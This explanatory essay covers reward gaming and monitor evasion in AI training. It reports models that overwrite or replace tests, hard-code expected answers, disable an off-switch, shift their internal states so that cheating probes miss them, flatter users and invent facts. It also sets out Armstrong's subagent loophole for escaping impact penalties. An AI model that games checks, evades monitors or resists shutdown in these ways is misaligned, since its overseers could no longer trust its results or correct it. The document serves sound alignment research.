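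Other patches eventually worked. Programs bred to repair faulty software deleted the files that held the correct answers, or got round a limit on processor time by sleeping forever. Changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours led to properly repaired software. Researchers chose these anecdotes because they were surprising, so the anecdotes don't show how often patches succeed. They also come from simulations with a fairly narrow range of possible behaviour, whereas Arbital predicts that substitution will recur each time a system gains new options.

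## How do penalties on side effects, length and toxicity get gamed?

The designer of a coding agent wants it never to overwrite tests. But many penalties apply to broader quantities, such as changes to the environment, words written or offensive language, and some amount of these is legitimate. A robot can't do its job without changing something, and some questions need long answers. The designer therefore has to define which part of the quantity is harmful, and the optimiser exploits mistakes in that definition.

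### Measuring a side effect

No designer can list everything that a robot might damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead penalise the agent for how far the world departs from a reference. The reward at time t becomes

R′ = R − λ × d(sₜ; bₜ)

Here sₜ is the actual state of the world, and bₜ is the *baseline*, the state to compare it with. The *deviation measure* d is the distance between the two. As in the earlier example of the robot and the vase, the agent can still cause side effects if the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

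The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but a penalty measured from it also counts changes the agent didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with a starting-state baseline and either of the two main deviation measures took the dish off the belt. An *inaction baseline*, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start, removes this incentive because the customer eats the sushi in that world too.

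A simple deviation measure is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum as soon as the agent can't get back, so an agent that has broken one vase can break another 99 without paying more. *Relative reachability* counts how many options the agent has destroyed. Let ρ(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x. In a predictable environment this is γᴺ, where N is the smallest number of steps from x to y and γ is at most 1, and it is zero if the agent can never get there. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all states:

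d(sₜ; bₜ) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, ρ(bₜ; s) − ρ(sₜ; s))

The sum runs over every possible state s, and |S| is the number of states. Suppose a room contains ten vases, and a state records which ones are broken. With γ = 1, breaking one vase puts half of the 1,024 states out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. A second broken vase raises it to 0.75, but the fifth adds only about 0.03. The deviation grows with the damage, but later vases add very little to it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, which could correct this.

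Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, count goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions that needn't resemble the true objective. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal alone. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty and the final reward are:

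Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

For example, suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 10 and 6 to the agent if it does nothing now. An action that changes these values to 7 and 8 has a penalty of 3 + 2 = 5. Dividing by 16 and multiplying by the default λ of 0.67 gives a deduction of about 0.21.

Spilled paint or a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often protect its ability to pursue the right one too. In Turner and colleagues' small test worlds, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough for this to work. The method penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that prevents its own shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost. When only losses were penalised, the agent disabled its off-switch.

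The weight λ can be too large here as well. Reaching the goal in these worlds earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero and so incurred a penalty of λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task. According to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), the original method has no principled way to set λ for a desired level of safety, gives no guarantee about how often violations occur, and requires the designer to compute the best achievable value of every auxiliary goal.

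### The vase on the conveyor belt

In another of Krakovna and colleagues' environments, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so a rescued vase is penalised as a deviation for the rest of the episode. The agent can collect the reward, then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break. Undoing one's earlier effects like this is called *offsetting*.

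Turner and colleagues' remedy is the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, rather than with having done nothing since the start. The agent receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once, at the time of the rescue. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so keeping it safe adds no further penalty.

Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 2 for each step of deviation from the inaction baseline. The deviation lasts 18 steps if the agent keeps the vase safe and six if it puts the vase back. With the stepwise baseline, suppose the agent receives a penalty of 10 each time it changes whether the vase will break.

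| | Net reward, inaction baseline | Net reward, stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Rescue the vase and keep it safe | 14 | 40 |
| Rescue the vase, then put it back | 38 | 30 |

A larger penalty weight would not help with the inaction baseline. With a penalty of 4 for each step of deviation, the agent would get −22 for keeping the vase safe and 26 for putting it back.

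Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern in training. They tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the best. On a scale where 1 is ideal, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98, but relative reachability with γ = 0.99 and the inaction baseline scored 0 even at its best weight, so the penalty caused the damage it was meant to prevent. Every penalty with the stepwise baseline did well. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline also did well when γ was 1 and only losses in reachability counted, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and the agent had no penalty to cancel.

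Attainable utility preservation also failed Turner and colleagues' version of this test with an inaction baseline and passed with a stepwise one. These test environments are tiny, and most of the agents that passed with the stepwise baseline had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing. The results are good evidence that the incentive exists, but they don't show that the stepwise baseline works in a complicated environment.

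### What the stepwise baseline leaves

Comparing only the next state would miss delayed harm. One step after an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact. By the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. The researchers therefore compare *rollouts*, which are predictions of what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on. With rollouts, the agent incurs a penalty as soon as it puts the vase on the belt.

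With rollouts, the agent is penalised for predicted damage even if it later prevents that damage. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not remove the penalty. If the measure penalises any change, closing the door could even add to the penalty. The stepwise baseline stops the agent from undoing its task, but also gives it no reason to prevent damage that its earlier actions would cause.

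One proposal is to go back to the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every step in which the task remains done. In the example above, a reward of 3 for each step the vase is safe would outweigh the penalty of 2. Lindner and colleagues raised three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects, many tasks have no distinct finished state, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to avoid being shut down. They concluded in 2021 that offsetting was still unsolved.

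Both inaction baselines also depend on it being safe to do nothing. A car on a winding road crashes if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent driving such a car would not be penalised for spilling coffee in it, because the coffee would also spill in the crash that inaction would cause.

In sensitive environments, even an ordinary movement eventually changes a great deal, including the weather. Lindner and colleagues argue that almost any action then looks like a large deviation, so an agent with a high penalty weight λ does nothing. Lowering λ lets the agent act, but the penalty no longer prevents real damage, because the measure doesn't distinguish a harmless change in the weather from a hurricane.

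### Building a second agent

With a stepwise baseline, an agent that does nothing always has a penalty of zero. Stuart Armstrong objects in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent could build a second agent and then do nothing while the second one acts.

In Armstrong's example, a robot earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how easily the first robot itself could reach a red button, its auxiliary goal. This robot can build another from nearby parts and program it to wait two turns, then pursue the builder's reward. During those two turns the builder can reach the red button exactly as easily as before, so building and activating the new robot incurs no penalty. The builder then does nothing for ever, and its penalty stays at zero whatever the new robot does.

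The inaction baseline leaves some restrictions in place. Suppose the builder starts eight moves from the red button and is penalised whenever it gets closer than that. The direct route to the blue button passes the red one, so the builder has to take a 28-turn detour. A second robot can take the direct route in nine turns, because the penalty depends on the builder's abilities and the builder hasn't moved. There is still a penalty if the second robot presses the red button. The penalty therefore still restricts what the two robots actually do, but this is a weaker limit than the original one on what the builder is able to do.

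For this to work, the builder has to give up some control over the new robot, because being able to order it to the red button would count as one of the builder's own abilities. Armstrong argues more generally that an agent can reduce such a penalty by restricting its own future actions, with or without a second robot. For instance, an agent that made itself unable to turn could walk straight past the red button, because it could no longer turn towards it.

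One possible defence of these penalties is to count the second robot's abilities as well as the builder's, but the designer would then have to define what counts as a second agent. Armstrong points out that the builder could instead roll a boulder on to its target, and it makes little sense to ask what else a rolling boulder could have done.

A realistic penalty would also use many auxiliary goals, and the second agent would have to keep the builder's prospects for all of them roughly constant. Armstrong agrees that this is demanding. But a capable agent in a complicated world would have many more ways to do it, and it only needs to reduce the penalty, not eliminate it.

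A more promising reply is to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. An agent seeks power mainly to do its task better, so any useful gain in power should raise the measure. This removes the mismatch between a penalty based on a red button and a task based on a blue one. Doing nothing still incurs no penalty, however. The second agent could also restrain the agent building it during construction, just long enough to keep the measured ability constant.

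Armstrong's argument is based on constructed examples, not observed behaviour. Turner and colleagues' agents could only move or stand still, so their experiments couldn't have revealed the loophole. The loophole is most likely to undermine penalties meant to stop an agent from gaining power. With an inaction baseline, a penalty for losing abilities still works when the agent can build other agents, because the original agent is still penalised for losing its own abilities.

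### Penalties on length

Reward models, which score answers by predicting what people would prefer, can learn to score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be longer. A language model trained on those scores can then raise its own scores by padding its answers.

A designer can subtract a fixed amount from the score for each word, or estimate how much of the score is due to length and subtract that. Suppose the reward model gives a 200-word answer 2.0 and a 400-word answer 2.4, and the designer estimates from many answers that each extra 100 words adds 0.3. Subtracting 0.6 for the longer answer's extra 200 words lowers its score to 1.8, so the shorter answer now scores higher.

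This *statistical correction* is meant to make the score neutral about length, whereas a length penalty lowers the reward for extra words even when the score is accurate. The correction's accuracy depends on the estimate. If padding really adds 0.1 per 100 words and the other 0.2 reflects better content, the longer answer should have scored 2.2 and won. The designer would need to compare answers with the same content and different lengths to separate the two effects.

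When models reason at length before answering, designers penalise length mainly to save computation. Length is easy to measure in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that a language model writes. In an experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, earned 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token, whether or not the answer was correct. After 50 training steps, its answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were 62 per cent shorter, and its accuracy had dropped by about a third.

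What the model gained can be calculated from the published figures. The last row of the table shows the same λ in a different formula, which penalises only correct answers for their length.

| | Before the penalty | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 35.6% |
| Average length in tokens | 78.4 | 29.4 |
| Average length charge | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Average reward, every answer charged | 0.15 | 0.21 |
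| Average reward, only correct answers charged | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The model lost 18 percentage points of accuracy but still improved its penalised reward, because the designers had set the length penalty so high that cutting 49 tokens raised the reward by more than the lost accuracy lowered it. With a per-token penalty (λ) below about 0.0037, the original answers would have scored higher than the shortened ones. Penalising the length of only correct answers would also have favoured the originals, assuming that correct answers were about as long as the others, because shortening a wrong answer would then not raise the reward.

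The experiment was a comparison for a rival method, so there was little reason to search for the best λ. It is evidence that a badly chosen length penalty can do considerable harm, but it doesn't show that every length penalty does.

The formula that penalises length only in correct answers has problems too. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that simply combining it with a reward for correctness often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't adjust for the problem's difficulty. With λ at 0.0001, for example, a correct 500-token answer to an easy problem loses 0.05, while a correct 6,000-token answer to a hard problem loses 0.6.

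Group normalisation can also make the penalty stronger than it looks, because in a group of two only the sign of the reward difference matters. If both answers are correct, training discourages the longer one as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer paired with a right one, however small λ is.

A designer can also vary the length penalty across the steps of an answer. In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a penalty on total length shortened the reasoning by more than 56 per cent on average, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell by 3.9 per cent. The paper attributes the drop to removing steps the model needed. A fixed penalty for each step badly hurt performance on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The paper's own method, which distributes the penalty unevenly across steps, achieved the same average accuracy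 as an even distribution, 53.4 per cent, with 3,486 tokens instead of 4,676.

A model could in principle game a length penalty by moving its work somewhere the penalty doesn't cover. If the penalty covers only the reasoning, for example, the model could continue reasoning in its final answer. This wasn't possible in the Llama experiment, because the penalty covered everything the model wrote. The fall in accuracy also suggests that the model did less useful work, since moving the work elsewhere should have left accuracy roughly unchanged.

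### Penalties on toxicity

Developers usually measure *toxicity*, meaning abusive or offensive language, with a classifier trained on text that people have labelled. Two studies from 2021 tested what happens when developers use such classifiers to make a language model less toxic. The studies used techniques such as filtering the training data and steering the model's choice of words, rather than reward penalties, but a penalty based on the same classifier would have the same errors.

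*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) compared how well models predicted different kinds of text before and after detoxification. Prediction got worse overall, but disproportionately so for African-American English and for text containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The study traces this to the labelled data, in which the toxic label often coincides with the dialect or with mentions of minorities. A classifier trained on that data can mistake either one for toxicity.

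Suppose a toxicity classifier scores harmless text 0.2 higher when it is in African-American English, and a model writes a tenth of its text in that dialect. The model can lower its average toxicity score by 0.02 by abandoning the dialect, without becoming any less abusive. It would also become less useful to people who write that way, and the toxicity score doesn't measure that harm.

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) compared classifier scores with human ratings. Detoxification lowered the classifier's scores after prompts in both African-American English and White-aligned English, but the scores stayed substantially higher for African-American English. Human raters found similar levels of toxicity in the two. They also found that filtering the training data had reduced toxicity, especially after African-American English prompts. The drop in the classifier's scores therefore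 reflected a real improvement, but the remaining gap between dialects was an error, which a developer relying on the classifier might have tried to close with more filtering.

That would probably have made another problem worse, because detoxification had already reduced the model's coverage of African-American English more than that of White-aligned English. The human evaluation used only 100 samples for each model and dialect, enough to cast doubt on a large gap but not to rule out a small one. Language models have changed since 2021, so the size of these effects may be different now. But the underlying cause is the labels in the classifier's training data, which a more capable language model doesn't correct.

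### Gaming or a poor definition?

One way to identify gaming is to ask whether the behaviour would still help the model if the score perfectly measured what the designer intended. A perfect measure of toxicity would give harmless text the same score in every dialect, so a model would gain nothing by avoiding a particular dialect. A model that lowers its score this way is therefore gaming an inaccurate measure. The reduction in toxicity that human raters confirmed is not gaming.

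The vase breaks because the designer defined a rescued vase as a deviation. The simulator already measured that deviation exactly, so the remedy is a different baseline rather than a better sensor. Putting the vase back is still gaming, since it cancels the agent's penalty and the vase breaks. Armstrong's second robot is also gaming, because the penalty stays low while the two robots together gain the power it was meant to limit. That penalty's definition is also at fault, since it covers only what the builder itself could do.

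The sushi, the open door and the shortened reasoning are examples of badly designed incentives, not gaming. The agent that takes the sushi prevents a change that the designer wrongly counted as harm, and the agent that leaves the door open has already been penalised for the damage. The Llama model actually wrote less, as its reward required. Its designers penalised useful and wasted tokens alike, heavily enough that it was worth getting answers wrong to save tokens. A more capable optimiser would only have followed these incentives more closely.

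## What happens when a model is trained against a detector of cheating?

An exploit such as overwriting a test is easier to define than a side effect. Whether a penalty for the exploit works depends mainly on how well a detector recognises it, and on whether the detector still recognises it after the model has trained against that detector.

Three experiments from 2026 tested such penalties on language models that write code, with different results. Khalifa and colleagues used arithmetic puzzles and suppressed most cheating with a small penalty. Jiang and colleagues used programming-contest problems and succeeded with some detectors and penalty weights but not others. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used interview-practice problems from LeetCode, and most of its models kept cheating under the simplest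 penalties.

Some of the detectors were *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal states (the numbers it computes while processing text). In the table, passing the tests is worth 1.

| | Arithmetic puzzles | Contest problems | LeetCode problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| How the model can cheat | Edit the test or the puzzle | Write the visible tests' answers into the code | Replace the function that runs the tests |
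| Main detector | Check against the true answer | Probe trained on similar attempts | Probe trained on other kinds of deception, or a judging model |
| Penalty weights | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.5 to 10 | 0.5 to 2, usually 1 |
| Attempts sampled in training | At least 120,000 | 960 to 2,880 | 102,400 |
| Runs per setting | No repeats reported | Usually 8 to 16, fewer in longer runs | 10 |

### When the detector catches every cheat

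Khalifa and colleagues applied their penalty to the model that had cheated on 96 per cent of puzzles. They identified cheats by comparing the test result with the true answer. Designers usually don't have the true answer, but the file comparison mentioned earlier would have caught the same attempts. The model therefore could not lower the penalised measure while still earning reward by cheating.

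The model also kept getting better at the puzzles under every penalty. Instructions not to tamper with the test suppressed cheating faster, but they made the model worse at solving the puzzles honestly. With a mild instruction, the model ended up solving about 40 per cent of the puzzles, and with a stricter one it solved none.

The break-even formula helps to explain why such small penalties worked. With a perfect detector, honest work earns more reward on average than cheating once the penalty exceeds 1 − s, where s is the share of puzzles the model can solve. A penalty of 0.75 is enough if the model solves more than 25 per cent, and a penalty of 0.25 is enough if it solves more than 75 per cent. When the researchers removed the cheating examples from the model's initial training, it went on to solve about 78 per cent, so either penalty would be enough for a well-trained honest model. On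 a puzzle the model can't solve, however, a caught cheat still earned at least 0.25 while an honest failure earned nothing, which may be why some cheating remained.

The researchers also tested the model on two sets of programming problems that it hadn't trained on. There the model cheated in a different way, by writing the answers to visible tests into its code. Without a penalty in training, 38 per cent of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of short problems, were cheats. With increasing penalties, the share fell to 15 per cent. On harder LeetCode problems, it fell from 14 to 3 per cent.

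Penalising one exploit made the model less likely to use another that the penalty didn't cover, which is the reverse of substitution. But 15 per cent is still five times the rate on HumanEval before any of this training. The figures rely on a judging model, which agreed with human labels on 86 per cent of the unpenalised model's HumanEval solutions and 90 per cent of its LeetCode solutions.

### How the weight and the detector interact

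In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the model couldn't edit the tests, but it could write code that recognised the visible test cases and printed the expected answers. The researchers told the model in the prompt that this would count as success. Before any reinforcement learning, the model cheated in about 22 per cent of attempts with this permission and in 0.9 per cent without it, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often cheating arises by itself.

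The main detector was a probe trained on the model's own attempts at other contest problems, where attempts that cheated were labelled as cheating even if the cheat failed. The series described earlier was typical. Across the training settings, penalties with weights of 2 and 10 cut the share of cheats among passing solutions from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent, and raised honest passes from 5–8 per cent of attempts to 27–32 per cent. Some of those honest solutions were wrong despite passing the visible tests, but the share of attempts that were honest and also passed hidden tests rose too, from 3–6 per cent to 16–17 per cent. The cheating rate for one unpenalised setting is 93 per cent in an appendix and 85 per cent in the main results, a difference too small to affect the comparison.

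At first, runs with weights of 1 and 0.5 still had a lot of cheating. Jiang and colleagues continued some of these runs well past the original 120 steps. They also compared their probe with a *self-report probe*. For this probe, they added a question after the finished code about whether the model had responded truthfully, followed by the answer "Yes", and read the model's internal states at that point.

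The table shows what each behaviour earned, calculated from the published suspicion scores on the assumption that 29.3 per cent of honest attempts pass. The model reached that pass rate in the continued runs with the main probe at weight 1.

| Detector | Weight | Reward for a passing cheat | Average reward for honest attempts | Cheats among passing solutions, steps 140–240 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
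| Main probe | 1 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.7% |
| Self-report probe | 1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 37.5% |
| Main probe | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 94.8% |
| Self-report probe | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 40.9% |

Cheating almost disappeared in the one case where honest solutions received more reward than cheats. In that case it had stopped entirely by steps 260 to 360, whereas with the self-report probe at the same penalty weight, 51 per cent of passing solutions were still cheats. Both probes could tell cheats from honest code, but the self-report probe gave cheats lower scores, so they received a smaller penalty.

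The calculation doesn't explain why the main probe did much worse than the self-report probe at a weight of 0.5, and Jiang and colleagues have no explanation either. The runs with the self-report probe at that weight varied widely. These runs also included training problems with a deliberately wrong visible test, which no honest solution could pass. On those problems, cheating still earned more than failing honestly at both weights.

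### When a detector's accuracy collapses

Jiang and colleagues measure a detector's accuracy by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen cheat a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest solution, with ties counting as half. Suppose two cheats score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest solutions score 0.5 and 0.1. The cheat scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a value below that means the detector tends to give honest solutions higher suspicion scores than cheats.

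By this measure, the text-based detector described earlier fell from 0.96 to 0.14 as cheating returned. The 0.14 is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.08 to 0.78, because most of the late cheats came from a few runs. Even the top of that interval is well below 0.96.

The researchers also used a detector based on 22 features of the code as a penalty. Over the same stretch of training, it kept an AUC of 0.98, and cheats made up 1.2 per cent of passing solutions on new problems, so reading only the finished code does not explain why the first detector failed. Before training, the two detectors had scored 0.967 and 0.973 on the same kind of task, so their scores did not indicate that only one would fail.

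A high AUC doesn't make a penalty safe either. AUC depends only on how the detector ranks solutions, but the penalty depends on the scores themselves. An early version of the self-report probe still had an AUC above 0.9 late in training, but it gave honest passing solutions an average score of about 0.2. With a penalty weight of 10, this reduced their reward by about 2, twice the reward for passing.

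In ten runs with this probe, the share of attempts that contained no code rose from 41 per cent at step 120 to 90 per cent at step 360, and honest passes fell from 18.5 to 2.2 per cent. There was no cheating at the end, so the training would have looked successful to a designer who checked only the cheating rate. The earlier upper limit on λ predicts this empty-submission problem. A version of the probe trained on more complete labels avoided the collapse, with 26 per cent of attempts still passing honestly in the last hundred steps.

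### Random errors and patterned errors

Wong and colleagues built three environments to study cheating that arises without encouragement: one for coding, one for medical advice and one for short biographies. They ran every setting ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. The prompts didn't encourage cheating and the training examples didn't demonstrate it, although the coding prompt named the function that runs the tests. They had described an earlier version of the coding environment in a 2025 blog post.

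A coding solution earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. In the standard setup, the researchers subtracted 3 points whenever the detector fired. They counted a run as a failure if cheats came to outnumber correct solutions, or if the share of correct solutions fell below half its original level.

All ten runs failed without a penalty, and most still failed with a penalty based on a probe or a judging model. Models trained against the judging model solved 12.7 per cent of test problems once the researchers closed the loophole, only slightly more than before training. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

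To find out why, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors that made only random mistakes, which give a model no pattern to exploit. They flipped the correct labels of randomly chosen attempts, so that the detector was right 90, 70 or 50 per cent of the time. The 90 and 70 per cent detectors did as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate before training.

The researchers explain the result for 90 per cent accuracy by comparing expected rewards. A cheat earns 3.5 and loses 3 nine times out of ten:

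3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

An honest attempt passes about 35 per cent of the time when cheating begins to spread, and loses 3 one time in ten:

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The second figure assumes that the detector wrongly flags a tenth of all honest attempts, including those that fail. If the reward omits the 0.5 for valid code and passing is worth 1, the two rewards become 0.1 and 0.25. These are the values in the earlier break-even example, where a weight of 1 was just above the required 0.81.

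By the same arithmetic, the actual penalties were too light from the start. On coding attempts collected before these runs, the probe caught 51 per cent of cheats and flagged 9.6 per cent of honest attempts, so its break-even weight was about 1.6. The judge caught 67 per cent and flagged 3.5 per cent, so its break-even weight was about 1.0. Wong and colleagues used a weight of 1, so cheating would have earned more reward than honest work even if the model had never learned to evade the probe.

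Comparing the real detectors with the simulated one at 90 per cent is therefore unfair. The simulated detector at 70 per cent is a better match for the probe, because the gap between detection rate and false-positive rate is 0.4 for the simulated detector and 0.41 for the probe. Cheating should have been about equally rewarding against both, but the simulated detector did at least as well as the probe. This supports the view that patterned errors are worse than random ones, though it doesn't show that the simulated detector prevented cheating.

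There is also direct evidence that the models learned to exploit patterns. In the three runs the researchers examined, the judge's accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training. The accuracy of three other judging models, not used in the training, fell by 30 to 34 per cent on the same solutions. A second detector is a useful check only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, a probe still caught nearly all the cheats that the text-based detector missed.

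Models trained against the probe at first relied on mistakes the probe already made. Once cheating was common, the models' internal states also changed, so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have using the original model's states. The average drop was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. The probe affected training only through its verdict, which was part of the reward, so a model can learn this without direct access to a probe. The internal changes were concentrated in and near the layer that the probe read, and the researchers worry that such changes could also mislead other tools for inspecting models.

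### Changing the weight and the threshold

Wong and colleagues also tried three thresholds for the probe's score, intended to flag 1, 5 and 10 per cent of honest behaviour. They chose the thresholds using examples of other kinds of deception. On coding attempts, the 10 per cent threshold flagged almost 40 per cent of honest work.

The next table applies the earlier formulas to the measured rates, again with s = 0.35. The last column shows the weight above which code that doesn't attempt the problem, and never triggers the probe, receives more reward than honest work.

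| Threshold | Cheats caught | Honest attempts flagged | λ must exceed | λ must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13% | 0.8% | 5.3 | 44 |
| Standard | 51% | 9.6% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Loose | 88% | 39.7% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The results partly follow these limits. Light penalties and strict thresholds didn't reduce cheating, and the models learned to cheat without first learning to evade the detector. Heavier penalties and looser thresholds suppressed more of it. Across the settings, models cheated less when the average penalty in the first 20 steps was larger relative to the rest of the reward (correlation −0.65). Larger penalties also went with larger shifts in the models' internal states, although the relationship was weaker (correlation −0.24).

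Under the formula, no weight is usable at the loose threshold, yet cheating fell. One run shows how this can happen. At the start, the probe flagged about 60 per cent of attempts, although none were cheats. Over 400 steps, the model's internal states shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, and the model never began to cheat. The formula has a fixed false-positive rate, but in this run the rate fell during training. The model had still learned to avoid the probe, so a later low reading would be harder to trust.

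The heaviest penalties caused a different failure. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and had a weight of 2, 40 per cent of runs ended with the model giving only wrong answers. The probe scored nearly every attempt as somewhat suspicious, so the average penalty was close to the reward for a correct solution, and most attempts in a group had negative rewards. A few worthless answers escaped the penalty, so they scored higher than honest failures, and training made them more common. Such collapses occurred in only 12 of the 670 runs in the whole study, and two of those 12 had nothing to do with a heavy penalty. Giving worthless answers was also how the model escaped the overly heavy penalty in the contest problems.

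### Dropping flagged attempts

*Screening* means leaving flagged attempts out of training instead of lowering their reward. To compare the two, suppose a group of four attempts contains an honest solution, a cheat the detector misses, a cheat it catches and an honest failure, and that the penalty is 2.

| | Advantage with a penalty | Advantage with screening |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.90 | 0.71 |
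| Missed cheat | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Caught cheat | −1.51 | 0 |
| Honest failure | −0.30 | −1.41 |

Penalising detected cheating pushes the model away from cheats the detector catches and towards cheats it misses, and so towards whatever distinguishes them. If detected cheats are screened out instead, they have no effect on training. This puts less pressure on the model to change the detector's input, but it also provides no training signal against cheating.

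Wong and colleagues observed both effects in their experiments. Screening with a probe completely prevented the shift in internal states, but cheating still spread because the probe missed some kinds of cheating from the beginning and those stayed in the training data. Screening with a judge brought no improvement.

Cheating also emerged in four of ten runs even when the researchers screened with perfect labels. They labelled an attempt as a cheat only if it both replaced the tests and got the problem wrong. Attempts that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in training with their full reward, so the model learned to replace the tests. A label for tampering itself would have removed these attempts. Jiang and colleagues give a similar reason for labelling attempted cheats rather than only successful ones.

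### Stronger judges and easier problems

The usual accuracy figures didn't show which judge would work better in training. The standard judge, Qwen3 235B, and the more capable GLM 5.1 each caught 67 per cent of cheats before training and flagged about 4 per cent of honest attempts. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 per cent of test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 per cent. Letting the judge reason before giving its verdict helped Qwen3 235B and made GLM 5.1 worse. Wong and colleagues tested only four judges and say the result needs more testing.

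Easier problems also reduced cheating, even without a detector. On the standard training set, where the model initially solved about 20 per cent of problems, every unpenalised run ended in cheating. On an easier set, where the model initially solved 49 per cent of problems, 60 per cent of unpenalised runs ended in cheating, and it began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps changed little.

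One reason is that a higher s reduces how much a model gains by cheating, as the break-even formula shows. Another is group normalisation. If 3 of 16 attempts solve a problem honestly and one cheats, the cheat's advantage is 1.73. If 8 solve it honestly, the advantage drops to 0.88. The cheat gets the same reward in both cases, but in the second case more attempts share that reward, so training reinforces the cheat less and strengthens more honest solutions alongside it. This benefit isn't available when the designer specifically wants the model to solve hard problems.

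Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons together in their other two environments. In the medical one, the model answers patients whose suggested diagnosis is wrong half the time. It earns 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with the patient's wrong suggestion. The standard probe didn't reduce this flattery. A looser threshold, easier questions and screening together reduced it by 22.4 percentage points, to about the rate of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by 1.2 points. The looser threshold flagged nearly half of the honest answers. With screening, those false alarms reduced the amount of training data but didn't teach the model that honest answers were bad.

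The biography reward gave twice as much weight to the number of facts as to their accuracy, and the model learned to invent facts. Using a more capable judge, a looser threshold and easier subjects cut the rate of biographies with invented facts by 86.2 percentage points. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points. The probe had detected 68 per cent of these biographies in earlier tests, but it detected only about 30 per cent of those the model produced during training.

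### Why the experiments disagree

The cases differ most clearly in how much the model could influence the measure. In the arithmetic puzzles, the model could influence it only through its honesty, and it found no way around the check in at least 120,000 attempts. The contest probe was trained on the same model's attempts at similar problems, while the standard LeetCode probe was trained on unrelated examples of deception and began with errors that training could exploit.

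One result from Wong and colleagues narrows the disagreement. They trained another probe on cheats from three of their own unpenalised runs, then used it as a penalty on a somewhat easier set of problems. It suppressed cheating, as the contest probe had. But when they used it in new runs with the problems in a different order, the model's internal states shifted by 0.32, at least as much as with the standard probe, so the probe was already weakening as a measure while the penalty still worked.

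The penalty weights also differed. Jiang and colleagues got their best results with weights of 2 and 10, well above break-even, whereas the LeetCode penalties were usually at or below it. Some failures that look like evasion may have happened because the penalty was too small.

Longer training can reverse a conclusion about which detector works better. Over the first 120 steps of the contest experiment, cheats made up 4.7 per cent of passing solutions to new problems with the text-based detector, compared with 30 per cent with the main probe at a weight of 1. In the continued runs, cheating rose to an average of about 20 per cent with the text-based detector and disappeared with the probe. The text-based detector's AUC had already dropped to 0.68 by the second half of the first 120 steps, which gave an earlier warning than the cheating rate. Even the longest contest runs sampled only 2,880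 attempts, about a thirty-fifth of the number in a LeetCode run, so the probe's success there is weaker evidence than the step counts suggest.

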